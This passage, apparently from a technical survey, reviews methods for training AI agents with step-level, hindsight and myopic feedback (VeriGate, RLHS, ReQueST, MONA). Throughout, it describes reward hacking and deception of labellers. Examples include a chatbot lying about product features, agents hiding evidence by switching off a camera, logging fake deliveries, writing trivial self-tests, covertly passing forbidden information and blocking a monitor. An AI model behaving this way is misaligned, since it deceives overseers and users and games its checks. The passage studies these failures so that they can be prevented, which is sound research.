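Training a model on learned step scores can also raise its scores without making its answers more correct. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found this in *VeriGate* when a model trained on step scores combined into a single reward. Those step scores matched correctness reasonably well on an easier set of maths problems, but much less well on harder ones.

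But outcome labels alone often provide no training signal. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several attempts at one problem and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, so there is nothing to reinforce. With a success rate of 5% and groups of eight, all eight fail 66% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that a small model got no reward on 46% of the problems in one maths set and 83% in a harder one.

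Their method, VeriGate, uses a program's verdict on the final answers whenever some attempts succeed and others fail. It uses step scores only when every attempt fails, and credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. They report that average accuracy rose by about 20% for the small model and 12% for a larger one, with less reward hacking than when step scores replace the verdict. They also prove that adding the same constant to every step's sum changes nothing. The proof doesn't cover adding a constant to every step's score, which can favour longer solutions, just as it could favour longer days for the courier.

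*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) assigns credit without step labels. After an attempt, the model computes how probable its action was, first in the original context and then with the final result added to the prompt. If adding the result raises the action's probability, the action gets a larger share of the reward. The method then compares actions from different attempts that were taken in the same observed state.

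With a small model, RELACE succeeded on 96.4% of household tasks in the text-based simulator ALFWorld and 79.4% of shopping tasks in WebShop. An earlier method that compares actions in matching states, without the hindsight step, reached about 91% and 74%. Most of the comparison figures come from other papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. The researchers caution that their weights measure an action's relevance to the result, not whether the action caused it. If every attempt at a task fails, every weighted reward is zero, so RELACE still depends on exploration to find a first success.

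| Work | Source of the labels | What the step signal means |
|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | People who knew the final answer | The step is correct, easy to check and makes progress |
| *Math-Shepherd* | A program that checks the answers of sampled continuations | The model can reach the right answer from here |
| *LeanPRM* | A proof checker | The step has a valid justification |
| *PRO-Step* | A language model, with a small human audit | The step meets written criteria for its type |
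| Agrawal and colleagues | A program for outcomes, learned models for steps | The step and those after it score well |
| Chakrabarti and Indurthi | The environment, for outcomes only | The action looks more plausible once the result is known |

### What a person can still review

Attempts in ALFWorld stop after 50 steps and those in WebShop after 15, which is short enough for a person to read from start to finish. The failed attempts in LongRCA Bench averaged 156 steps. At the 30 seconds per step that PRM800K's instructions allowed, checking an attempt of that length would take 78 minutes. It would probably take longer in practice, because an agent's action may depend on a file it opened a hundred steps earlier, while a line of algebra usually follows from the lines just above it.

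Human outcome labels also take a lot of time to collect. In *Counsel*, people needed 20 to 30 minutes to review one attempt, so a thousand verdicts would take 330 to 500 hours. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, those verdicts would reach back 44 steps, less than a third of a 156-step attempt. Another thousand would extend that by about seven steps.

It therefore makes sense to have programs check outcomes wherever they can, and to have people label selected steps. Labellers should judge whether each step was valid given what the agent knew, since agreement in *PRO-Step* was lowest on whether a thought was useful. But valid steps don't guarantee progress, as the long runs of neutral steps in PRM800K's first phase showed, so outcome labels are still needed to reward finishing the task.

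## Showing labellers the consequences instead of asking them to predict

A labeller who judges "far" on its own has to guess what the courier will do at the depot. The designer can remove the guesswork by letting the day continue, in a simulator or in real life, and showing the labeller how it ends.

### Running a supplied policy to the end

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare two actions by simulating both. The simulator starts in a chosen state, takes the first action and then follows a supplied policy until the attempt ends. It does the same for the second action, starting from the same state. The comparison is between the two finished trajectories, and the algorithm records the first action of the preferred trajectory as the better one.

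For the courier, "far" is the better choice only when the supplied policy delivers with probability p above 0.3. If the policy delivers one day in ten, "far" is worth 0, and a labeller who sees the results is right to prefer "near". The labeller no longer has to forecast anything, but the label still describes Q_π for whichever policy the designer supplied.

The method deals with this by working in rounds. In each round, it compares actions in many sampled states, trains a model to rank the actions in each state, and uses the resulting policy for the next round. At the depot, "deliver" beats "go home" under any supplied policy, because both end the day. The new policy therefore delivers, and in the second round "far" is worth 9. This works only if the simulator can start at the depot, even if the courier never goes there. Fürnkranz and colleagues call the need for such a simulator "a strong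 prerequisite".

Chance causes another problem when the feedback has no numbers, because the algorithm then counts how often each action wins. At p = 0.4, "far" is the better choice, worth 3 on average, but it wins only 40% of the comparisons. Counting wins favours "near" until p passes 0.5. A reward model can avoid this error by learning separate scores for days with and without a delivery, then averaging them.

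Comparing pairs of actions gets more information from each simulation than looking for the single best action. In a pole-balancing task with nine possible actions, simulations identified one clearly best action in 27% of states, but in 78% they showed which action was better in at least one pair.

The researchers also applied the method to a simulated cancer treatment, in which a policy chose one of four chemotherapy doses each month for six months. Earlier work had given a patient's death a reward of −60, a number the researchers considered arbitrary. Their version needs only a rule for comparing outcomes. Survival ranks above death, and when both patients survive, one treatment ranks above the other if it is better on peak toxicity or final tumour size and no worse on the other measure. If each treatment is better on one measure, neither ranks higher. On 200 new simulated patients, the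 learned policy ranked better for survival than random dosing or any fixed dose.

A program applied the rule, so no doctor compared anything. Doing this by hand would take a lot of work, because four doses make six pairs and the method ran ten comparisons for each pair, or 60 per state in every round.

### Showing customers how a purchase turned out

The value of a chatbot's advice depends on what people do with it after the conversation. *Position* (2026) points out that labels are easy to collect within a single session, but longer-term outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into frequent training signals.

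Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate those outcomes before asking for feedback. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They define a person's utility as the discounted sum of rewards from what the person does after the conversation, and distinguish two ways of estimating it:

foresight value = expected utility, given what the person believes after the conversation

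hindsight value = expected utility, given what a separate simulator predicts about the world

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making people too optimistic, but it can't raise the hindsight value that way if the simulator never sees the conversation. This is because the chatbot's words then affect the outcome only through the person's decisions.

In the shopping experiment, buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature has a utility of −1. Otherwise, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing, and so expects and gets a utility of 0. If it falsely claims that one of the televisions is 8K, the customer expects a utility of 1 but gets −1. Immediate feedback therefore rewards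 the lie, while hindsight feedback penalises it.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied all the training labels. It played a customer who talked to the chatbots of two shops and decided what to buy from each. It then simulated the outcomes, such as whether a product had the required feature, before choosing the shop with the better service. The customer learns only about the product they bought in "partial hindsight" and about all the options in "oracle hindsight".

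The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Both measures run from −1 to 1. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model's scores to train the language model, and DPO is direct preference optimisation.

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
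|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback produced almost perfect ratings, but customers would have been better off buying nothing. In the other two settings, training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction but lowered utility, and training on hindsight feedback improved utility.

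Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, split evenly between the two versions. Participants had a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
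|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for a designer because people couldn't tell the two chatbots apart when they gave the kind of rating companies usually collect. The differences in the other rows are large and statistically clear. But the purchases were imaginary, and participants learned the outcome within minutes.

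The human study tested the finished chatbots, so it doesn't show whether a language model is a good substitute for human labellers. To test that, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority every time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, a model that agreed with the majority 80% of the time would still match it on all ten about one time in nine.

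### When the simulation stops too early or is wrong

A simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this matters if labellers choose according to the logistic curve. When labellers see N steps of consequences, the difference in return behind their choice is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (largest reward − smallest reward) / (1 − γ)

The error shrinks towards zero as N grows, but it can shrink slowly. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the error is at most 9 when N is 0 and at most about 1.1 when N is 20. With γ = 0.99, it takes almost 460 steps to bring the upper bound down to 1.

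The theorem covers outcomes that are cut short but not ones that are wrong. The researchers argue that a separate simulator's mistakes do less harm than a labeller's, because the chatbot can't influence them by what it says. But an agent can still learn to favour whatever the simulator overrates. Suppose the simulated courier delivers half the time and the real one a fifth of the time. "Far" then looks worth 4 but is really worth 1, and an agent trained on the simulated outcomes goes far every day.

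The researchers tested a weaker simulator by using the chatbot's own small model to simulate the outcomes. With PPO, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But simulating what happens after someone follows career advice would be much harder than checking whether a television has 8K resolution, which is close to looking it up in a list. The researchers acknowledge that a simple query may not be enough for processes with many stages. Training on outcomes also gives the agent an incentive to pursue reward over several steps, which makes multi-step reward hacking possible again.

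Someone who sees the true outcome of a purchase can still miss a better alternative. In one failure case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight presented the $950 one as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770/950 = 0.81. A customer who then learns that the racks adjust has no reason to complain, because partial hindsight doesn't reveal the cheaper dishwasher. Oracle hindsight would reveal it, but real buyers rarely find out how every alternative would have worked out.

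### Asking again after people have acted

Labellers can judge real outcomes without a simulator, but only after those outcomes have happened. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, propose collecting feedback twice, once straight after a conversation with a chatbot and again after the person has had a chance to act on the advice. Their browser extension, BITE, prompts the person for the first rating when a conversation concerns a topic such as travel, shopping or homework. It prompts them for the second when they open an email, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation.

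Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, an average of 44 hours later. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy a chatbot had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another followed only part of a travel plan, finding it useful for narrowing options but unreliable on hotel prices.

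The drop in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the researchers tested five kinds of rating. Even if nothing had changed, at least one of five independent tests would reach significance about 23% of the time. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations. An email on the same topic also doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and they didn't train a model on the ratings.

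The second rating isn't necessarily better. The researchers mention hindsight bias as a possible explanation for some of the changes. A person who knows that a trip went badly may blame advice that was sensible when they got it.

Luck also makes real outcomes slow to learn from. Suppose the courier delivers on 40% of its trips to the depot. "Far" is better than "near" by 1 on average, but each trip totals either 9 or −1. It would take nearly 100 trips for a difference of 1 to reach two standard errors. A courier in training would probably have changed its behaviour by then, so the early results would describe a policy it no longer follows.

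*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a consequence that arrives much sooner, the user's next message. If someone asks for a yes or no and then complains about getting something else, the model recalculates how probable each part of its answer was, given the complaint. Training then discourages the parts that became less probable. RELACE uses the final result of a task in a similar way. Learning from the next message catches mistakes that users notice and mention at once, but not problems that appear later, such as a hotel that turns out to be noisy.

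### Labelling behaviour that hasn't happened yet

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that shows labellers imagined behaviour before the agent acts, because some consequences are too dangerous to wait for. ReQueST first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions from unlabelled data. It then generates trajectories from that model and asks the labeller to mark each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns from these labels, and the agent plans using both models.

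As in the standard procedure, labellers judge only what they see, and the algorithm accounts for later rewards. In the courier example, ReQueST could generate a delivery and ask labellers to judge it before the courier had chosen to make one, if the data used to learn the environment included something similar.

To choose what to show, ReQueST looks for the trajectory τ with the highest

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

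Here p(τ) is how plausible the trajectory is under the learned model, and J(τ) measures how useful a label would be. The method uses four versions of J, each of which favours a different kind of behaviour:

- behaviour about which the reward models disagree
- behaviour with a high predicted reward, which can expose reward hacking
- behaviour with a low predicted reward, to check what counts as unsafe
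- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far

A small λ allows strange but informative trajectories, and a large one keeps them realistic. The best value depended on the task. On a simple navigation task, unrealistic trajectories were essential, because the agent had to learn about a trap it rarely came near in training. In a car-racing game, fully realistic trajectories worked best. On the navigation task, ReQueST detected every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap, while agents that learned from real behaviour failed 75% of the time. The researchers had designed that task to favour imagined behaviour, and a program did all the labelling.

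Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the test with people. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so the system could learn to simulate it, and another 10 hours labelling simulated clips by drawing a curve to show how good each moment was.

The agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and contractors caused all of them by mistake while exploring.

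The contractors' instructions were to base their curves on the distance to the nearest visible apple, so the labels rewarded progress rather than each moment's own worth. An agent that maximised them would walk up to an apple and stand there, so the researchers had to program a separate bonus for eating. When they used simple labels for good, unsafe and neutral instead, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten.

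The method also assumes that people can recognise an unsafe state when they see one. Rahtz and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for current tasks but possibly too strong for future systems, which may tamper with their own rewards in ways people can't recognise.

### When labellers can't see everything that happened

Watching an outcome helps only if the labeller can see the parts that matter. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study labellers who see only part of what an agent does. In their model, the labeller works out what probably happened from what is visible, estimates the return, and chooses between trajectories with probabilities given by the usual logistic curve. Standard training then treats these estimates as the true returns, so the agent learns to make its work look good.

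Suppose the courier's deliveries now succeed only half the time, so a trip to the depot with the camera on is worth −1 + 5 = 4. The courier can switch off its camera, which lowers its reward by 1. A labeller who sees a dark screen believes that the delivery succeeded with probability 0.8. The trip then looks worth −2 + 8 = 6 but is worth −2 + 5 = 3, and the courier learns to switch the camera off. If the labeller assumed a success rate of 0.5, the trip with the camera off would look worth 3, and the courier would leave the camera on.

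The main theorem describes what can go wrong in general. Averaged over a policy's behaviour,

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

For the dark trip this is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6, because the labeller overestimates failed trips by 8 and underestimates successful ones by 2, and each outcome happens half the time.

Suppose training settles on the policy that looks best, and that this policy has a higher apparent return but a lower true return than the truly best policy. By the equation, the labeller must overestimate the chosen policy more than the best one, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which they call overjustification, or both. The theorem assumes unlimited labels and that the same events always look the same to the labeller. It also applies to direct preference optimisation, so training without a reward model doesn't avoid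 the problem.

The dark camera is an example of deceptive inflation, in which a labeller who is too trusting encourages the agent to hide information. A labeller who is too suspicious can cause overjustification, in which the agent learns to show off its work. For example, suppose an agent installs software with a tool that prints nothing when it succeeds. The labeller assumes that the agent skipped the step, so the agent learns to print long logs that the user would rather not see.

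The designer can try to correct for this by including the labeller's beliefs in the preference model. This correction led to the best policy in three of four small tests with simulated labellers, while standard training failed in all four. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the labels in that test didn't fully determine the returns.

No number of labels can remove that kind of ambiguity. For dark trips, the labels depend only on an average return in which success counts for 0.8 and failure for 0.2. If we lower the return of an unseen success by 1 and raise the return of an unseen failure by 4, neither the average nor any label changes. But deliveries actually fail half the time, so the dark trip would now be worth 4.5 instead of 3, which is more than an honest trip. Even a designer who knew the labeller's beliefs exactly couldn't tell from the labels which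 set of returns was right.

The researchers suggest combining many labels that are easy to collect and based on partial views with a few that are harder to collect and based on everything that happened. For the courier, someone could check with the recipients after a sample of dark trips and label successes and failures separately. The check has to be independent of the courier, because an agent that reports its own results can mislead the labeller about those too.

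## Leaving foresight to the labeller: approval of single steps

An independent check on the courier's deliveries works only if someone thinks to make it. An algorithm that plans over many steps may find a strategy that nobody thought to check, and that strategy may score well only because of an error in the reward. One response is to stop the algorithm from planning. Labellers rate each action by how useful they expect it to be, without seeing what it leads to, and the algorithm trains each action only on its own rating, so all the foresight comes from the labellers.

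### Reward hacking that takes several steps

Suppose the courier gets its reward for a delivery when a scanner at the depot logs the parcel. A third option at the start of the day is to pick up a spare scanner on the way to the depot, for a reward of −2 instead of −1. With the spare scanner, the courier can log a batch of deliveries that never happened, for a reward of 20. The dishonest day totals 18 and the honest one 9, so an algorithm that adds up later rewards will learn to choose the dishonest day once the courier has tried it.

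*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. An undesired strategy earns a high return, and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that return but not sufficient alone. Picking up the scanner earns nothing by itself, but the courier can't log false deliveries without it. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward immediately, as when a chatbot flatters a user.

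Designers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice the problem, but they may not notice it if they can't understand the strategy. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strategy that wins is good even if it baffles people. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or an exploit, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that we can't count on people to tell which.

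### From approval-directed agents to MONA

In 2014 Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on comparing clips, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An action has to look good to both the agent and the person, so the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions. However, Christiano argued that mistakes should be milder, because careless ratings would produce a half-hearted agent rather than one that works hard towards the wrong goal.

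The scale of the ratings matters. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the person knows whether it will. If the person rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses, however terrible a collapse would be. If the person would instead rate crossing a doomed bridge at −1,000, the expected rating for crossing is about −9 and the agent takes the detour.

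In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) still describes the simplest plausible approach to alignment as one in which people rate actions by how much they expect to like the consequences. The first difficulty he lists is that consequences are hard to evaluate.

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, turns this idea into a training method. Its objective differs from the ordinary one in a single term:

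Ordinary reinforcement learning: choose the a with the highest r(s, a) + γ × the expected V(s′)

MONA: choose the a with the highest r(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_A is the labeller's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. V comes from rewards the agent later collects, whereas r_A is only a forecast. In practice, a single rating can cover both of MONA's terms. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the foresight that comes from V "foresight-via-optimization" and the foresight that comes from r_A "foresight-via-reward".

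A labeller who expects the depot to be worth 10 gives "far" a total of −1 + 10 = 9. If they see no use for a spare scanner, they give picking it up a total of −2 + 10 = 8, so the courier leaves it alone even if the labeller doesn't suspect fraud. But MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, so a courier that somehow arrived at the depot with the scanner would still log the false deliveries, because that one step earns 20.

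TAMER agents also rely on human foresight, because they choose whichever action they predict the human will rate highest, although that research wasn't about reward hacking. Most developers who use process supervision now label each step but still add up the scores over the attempt, so a later reward can reinforce an earlier step that set it up.

Farquhar and colleagues express the difference as a theorem about incentives. They draw a diagram with arrows from an action to the states and rewards it affects. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a quantity that training maximises. When the agent acts at step i:

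- ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control the states and rewards at step i and every later step
- MONA gives it an incentive to control only the state, the reward and the approval at step i

MONA leaves later rewards out of the quantity it maximises for each action, so the action's effects on later states can't change that quantity. The agent can still gain by convincing the labeller that its action will turn out well.

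### Keeping results out of the approval

The method requires that approval doesn't depend on what actually happens after the action. Labellers may read the agent's explanation, consult a prediction market or commission a research project, but they may not look at the action's result. This rules out step labels computed from sampled continuations, such as those of *Math-Shepherd*.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. Their main experiments use the second.

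| Source of approval | How multi-step reward hacking could return |
|---|---|
| The labeller predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Only through steps that would help the labeller's own plan, which also limits the agent most |
| The labeller predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The labeller mistakes preparation for a hack for useful work |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Forecasters expect a high score without mentioning that a hack produces it |
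| The labeller finishes the task in a simulator, and the score counts | The agent steers the labeller into completing the hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Any hack, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

More accurate forecasts of reward aren't always safer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if r_A equals the expected V∗ of the next state. But that policy is optimal for the reward as written, which gives 20 for false deliveries. With that forecast, picking up the scanner totals −2 + 20 = 18, and the courier commits the fraud.

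### An agent that writes its own tests

In the most informative experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem in the first step and a program to solve it in the second. A second copy of the model rates whether each test is valid and correct, but is not told to check whether the tests cover the whole problem. The program's score is the share of these tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length.

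Both training methods used the same ratings and scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the program's score to reinforce both the program and the tests that came before it, while MONA uses it to reinforce only the program. The researchers did ten training runs with each method and measured true performance with separate, high-quality tests that the agent never saw.

Ordinary reinforcement learning earned more of the measured reward, but its programs did worse on the separate tests. One problem asked for a program to sort a list. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the input unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list.

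The reason MONA avoids trivial tests is less obvious, since such tests are correct and should get full marks. Filan presses this point in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a 2025 interview with one of MONA's developers. Lindner replies that the rater probably also favoured thorough tests, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team never tried rewarding correctness alone, but he would still expect MONA to avoid trivial tests in that case, because nothing would push the agent towards them. The comparison between the methods is fair because both used the same rater, but MONA's success may have depended on that rater's slight preference for thorough tests.

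The agent also found a single-step hack, writing a program that lists every test input with its expected output. MONA would not have prevented this, but the length penalty removed the incentive to do it.

In another two-step experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to pass forbidden information to itself in the summaries, and MONA did not. The researchers also built a game in which two agents bid in repeated auctions and could profit by colluding, but the agents never settled on collusion under either method, so the game couldn't test MONA. Both successful experiments used short tasks that the researchers designed to make reward hacking easy to see.

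### How far ahead, and with how good a forecast

A small grid world allowed longer plans. The agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. The agent can collect the reward twice by first blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the planning horizon, which is how many steps of reward the agent considers, from 1 (MONA) to the full 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). They calculated the approval from a policy that does the task as intended, then added random noise to imitate poor forecasts. With accurate approval, the agent behaved well at a horizon of 1 and was more likely to block the camera at longer horizons. When the approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave strong performance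 without reward hacking.

An agent trained without approval avoided reward hacking better than one whose approval came from the noisiest forecasts, though it needed a longer horizon to complete the task. When the hack required blocking the camera with two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons remained safe. Designers can't rely on this, because they won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

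The researchers also trained neural networks on the grid, with perfect approval. Using the released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary reinforcement learning ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of attempts, compared with 0.0% for MONA. MONA did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. It also stopped the hack in an agent that began training with a policy of always blocking the camera. This suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces, and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the hack.

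In these experiments, the simulated labeller already knew how to do the task. Heath replaced that labeller with two simple models that learn from sampled attempts. One predicts whether the agent will behave as intended, and the other predicts whether it will hack the reward. The approval is the first prediction minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

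Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The design also requires examples that someone has already identified as reward hacking, and MONA is supposed to remove the need for them.

### Foresight against hindsight

Labellers could simulate what happens next to improve their forecasts, but an agent can learn to exploit the simulation. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used that decision's score as the approval. The agent could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it soon learned to slant the summaries so that the frozen model's decisions scored well, which brought the forbidden information back into use even though the training was still myopic.

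This is a warning for methods that run a supplied policy to the end of the task, as Fürnkranz and colleagues do, because the agent can learn to exploit even a fixed policy.

The case for hindsight is that people can misjudge a step before they see its outcome. In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, people rated an honest and a misleading chatbot almost equally until they learned how their purchases had turned out. A labeller who approves a single step also judges it before seeing the outcome, so MONA would reinforce any false claim that the customer believed.

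Farquhar and colleagues classify this kind of behaviour as single-step reward hacking and accept that MONA can't solve it. For future systems that far exceed human abilities, they think it is safer to keep results out of the feedback and address single-step hacking separately, for example by giving labellers better tools for evaluating actions.

Neither team tested both foresight and hindsight feedback on a task where an agent could both mislead the labeller and tamper with the outcome. Until someone does, the choice depends on whether misleading the labeller or tampering with the outcome is easier for the agent. A shop's chatbot can lie about a television's resolution but can't change it, so hindsight is better there. An agent that writes its own tests controls the evidence of its success, so foresight is safer.

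A partial compromise is to show the labeller only the immediate result of an action. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post recommends this for agents that operate a computer. If the agent clicks "Menu" while trying to book a table, a labeller who sees the next page can tell that the click didn't help. The commenter considers this safe, but nobody tested it in these experiments.

### What the courier gives up

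Leave the scanner aside and return to the original choice. The courier goes to the depot only if

−1 + forecast > 2, that is, forecast > 3

This condition doesn't include the depot's true value. If the depot is worth 10 and the labeller forecasts 2, the courier stays nearby and earns 7 a day less than it could. If the depot is worth nothing and the labeller forecasts 4, the courier goes there every day and earns −1 instead of 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning would correct either mistake after enough trips. MONA corrects them only if labellers revise their forecasts. The more closely those forecasts follow the results of earlier trips, the more the method resembles ordinary reinforcement learning.

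Any forecast above 3 leads to the same choice as the true value of 10, so the forecast doesn't have to be accurate. If labellers' forecasts follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, only about 8% of them fall below 3, but forecasts would need to be more accurate if the true value were closer to that threshold.

An agent trained with MONA can still do better than the labeller. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r_A equals the value of continuing as some expert would, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as that expert from every state. Suppose an expert always goes to the depot but delivers only one time in five. For this expert, reaching the depot is worth 2 and the whole day is worth 1. A courier trained with this expert's values as r_A stays nearby and earns 2, which is more than the expert earns but far below the possible 9.

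A second round of training could base the forecast on the new courier's ability to deliver, which would raise the depot's value to 10. Repeating this is policy iteration, a standard way of finding the optimal policy, and it would eventually also bring back the scanner fraud.

No one knows how much this reduces performance in practice. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably not have found AlphaGo's 37th move, because people were surprised that it was a good move. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that this is the best example, since commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He points instead to openings that look bad until someone plays them forward about ten moves. He suggests training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it surpasses that amateur. Lindner is optimistic because evaluating is often easier than inventing, and he regularly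 recognises good research proposals that he wouldn't have come up with himself.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring instead. They think MONA may be justified when even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the designer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

### How large a step should be

MONA treats whatever happens between two ratings as one step, so the designer decides how much the agent can do before someone judges it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps as large as labellers can evaluate accurately, provided that the agent can't do unacceptable damage within one step. Lindner gives the example of letting an agent work on a research task for an hour and then judging its approach, instead of judging the result after a day. He notes that chatbot training is already close to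 MONA, because it usually optimises one response at a time.

A longer horizon usually, but not always, makes an agent more capable and gives it more scope for multi-step hacking. In the researchers' example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead is drawn to a tempting middle stage and ends up with −91.

The method relies on single actions being easier to evaluate than long plans. A good argument for this is that one action gives an agent fewer ways to mislead the labeller and less chance to reach situations that people have never seen. But in the studies of long computer tasks, annotators agreed far more often on whether an attempt had succeeded than on which step had caused a failure, so a single step may be harder to judge even if it is harder to fake. For very capable agents, Farquhar and colleagues expect that the step may have to be short,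 but they don't know how short.

### The debate over myopic training

Richard Ngo argued against myopic training in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, take two of his concerns seriously. The first is that an agent may plan even though training never rewards planning. It could reason about its own goals and choose a single action that commits its future selves to them. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the agents that perform well in other ways may also be the ones that do this. MONA removes the incentive to plan this way, but that doesn't guarantee the agent will behave well.

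The second concern is that labellers who judge a step by imagining its outcome can be fooled by a reward hack before it happens. In Ngo's example, as Filan retells it, an AI system is writing a book, and a labeller judges the first paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. The labeller foresees that the book will sell well, but not that it will be propaganda for AI. The labeller therefore gives the paragraph high approval, and myopic training reinforces the first step of a long-term plan.

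Lindner accepts that a policy which exploits labellers in this way could be optimal under MONA, but argues that training is unlikely to find such a policy. Training improves the agent through small changes, and the early steps of a hack usually look odd or pointless to a labeller. Filan counters with the example of an AI system that makes chemicals and happens to make one that leaves people slightly woozy and pleased. A labeller who expects to like the result approves, and each slightly stronger version gets a little more approval. Lindner's only reply is that such coincidences should be rare.

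They conclude that the danger depends on a particular mixture of knowledge and ignorance. The earlier example of the spare scanner, which the courier picks up only if the total exceeds the 9 for "far", illustrates this.

| What the labeller foresees | Forecast | Total for picking up the scanner | Courier's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use for the scanner | 10 | 8 | Far |
| A reward of 20, but not that the deliveries are false | 20 | 18 | Pick up the scanner |
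| The false deliveries, which the labeller rates as worthless | 0 | −2 | Far |

Lindner thinks the middle row will be uncommon when a person makes the forecast, because it is hard to predict a high score without seeing how the agent will get it. A prediction market could produce that case more easily, since traders can profit from forecasting the score without explaining it.

Filan thinks labellers could also end up approving steps for their outcomes when the agent delegates. Suppose an agent proposes to set up a company and instruct it to maximise profit. A labeller can reasonably predict that the company will make money without knowing how, and approve the step on that basis. Lindner agrees that the approval then depends on the outcome again, and says the team has no general method for designing approval that avoids this.
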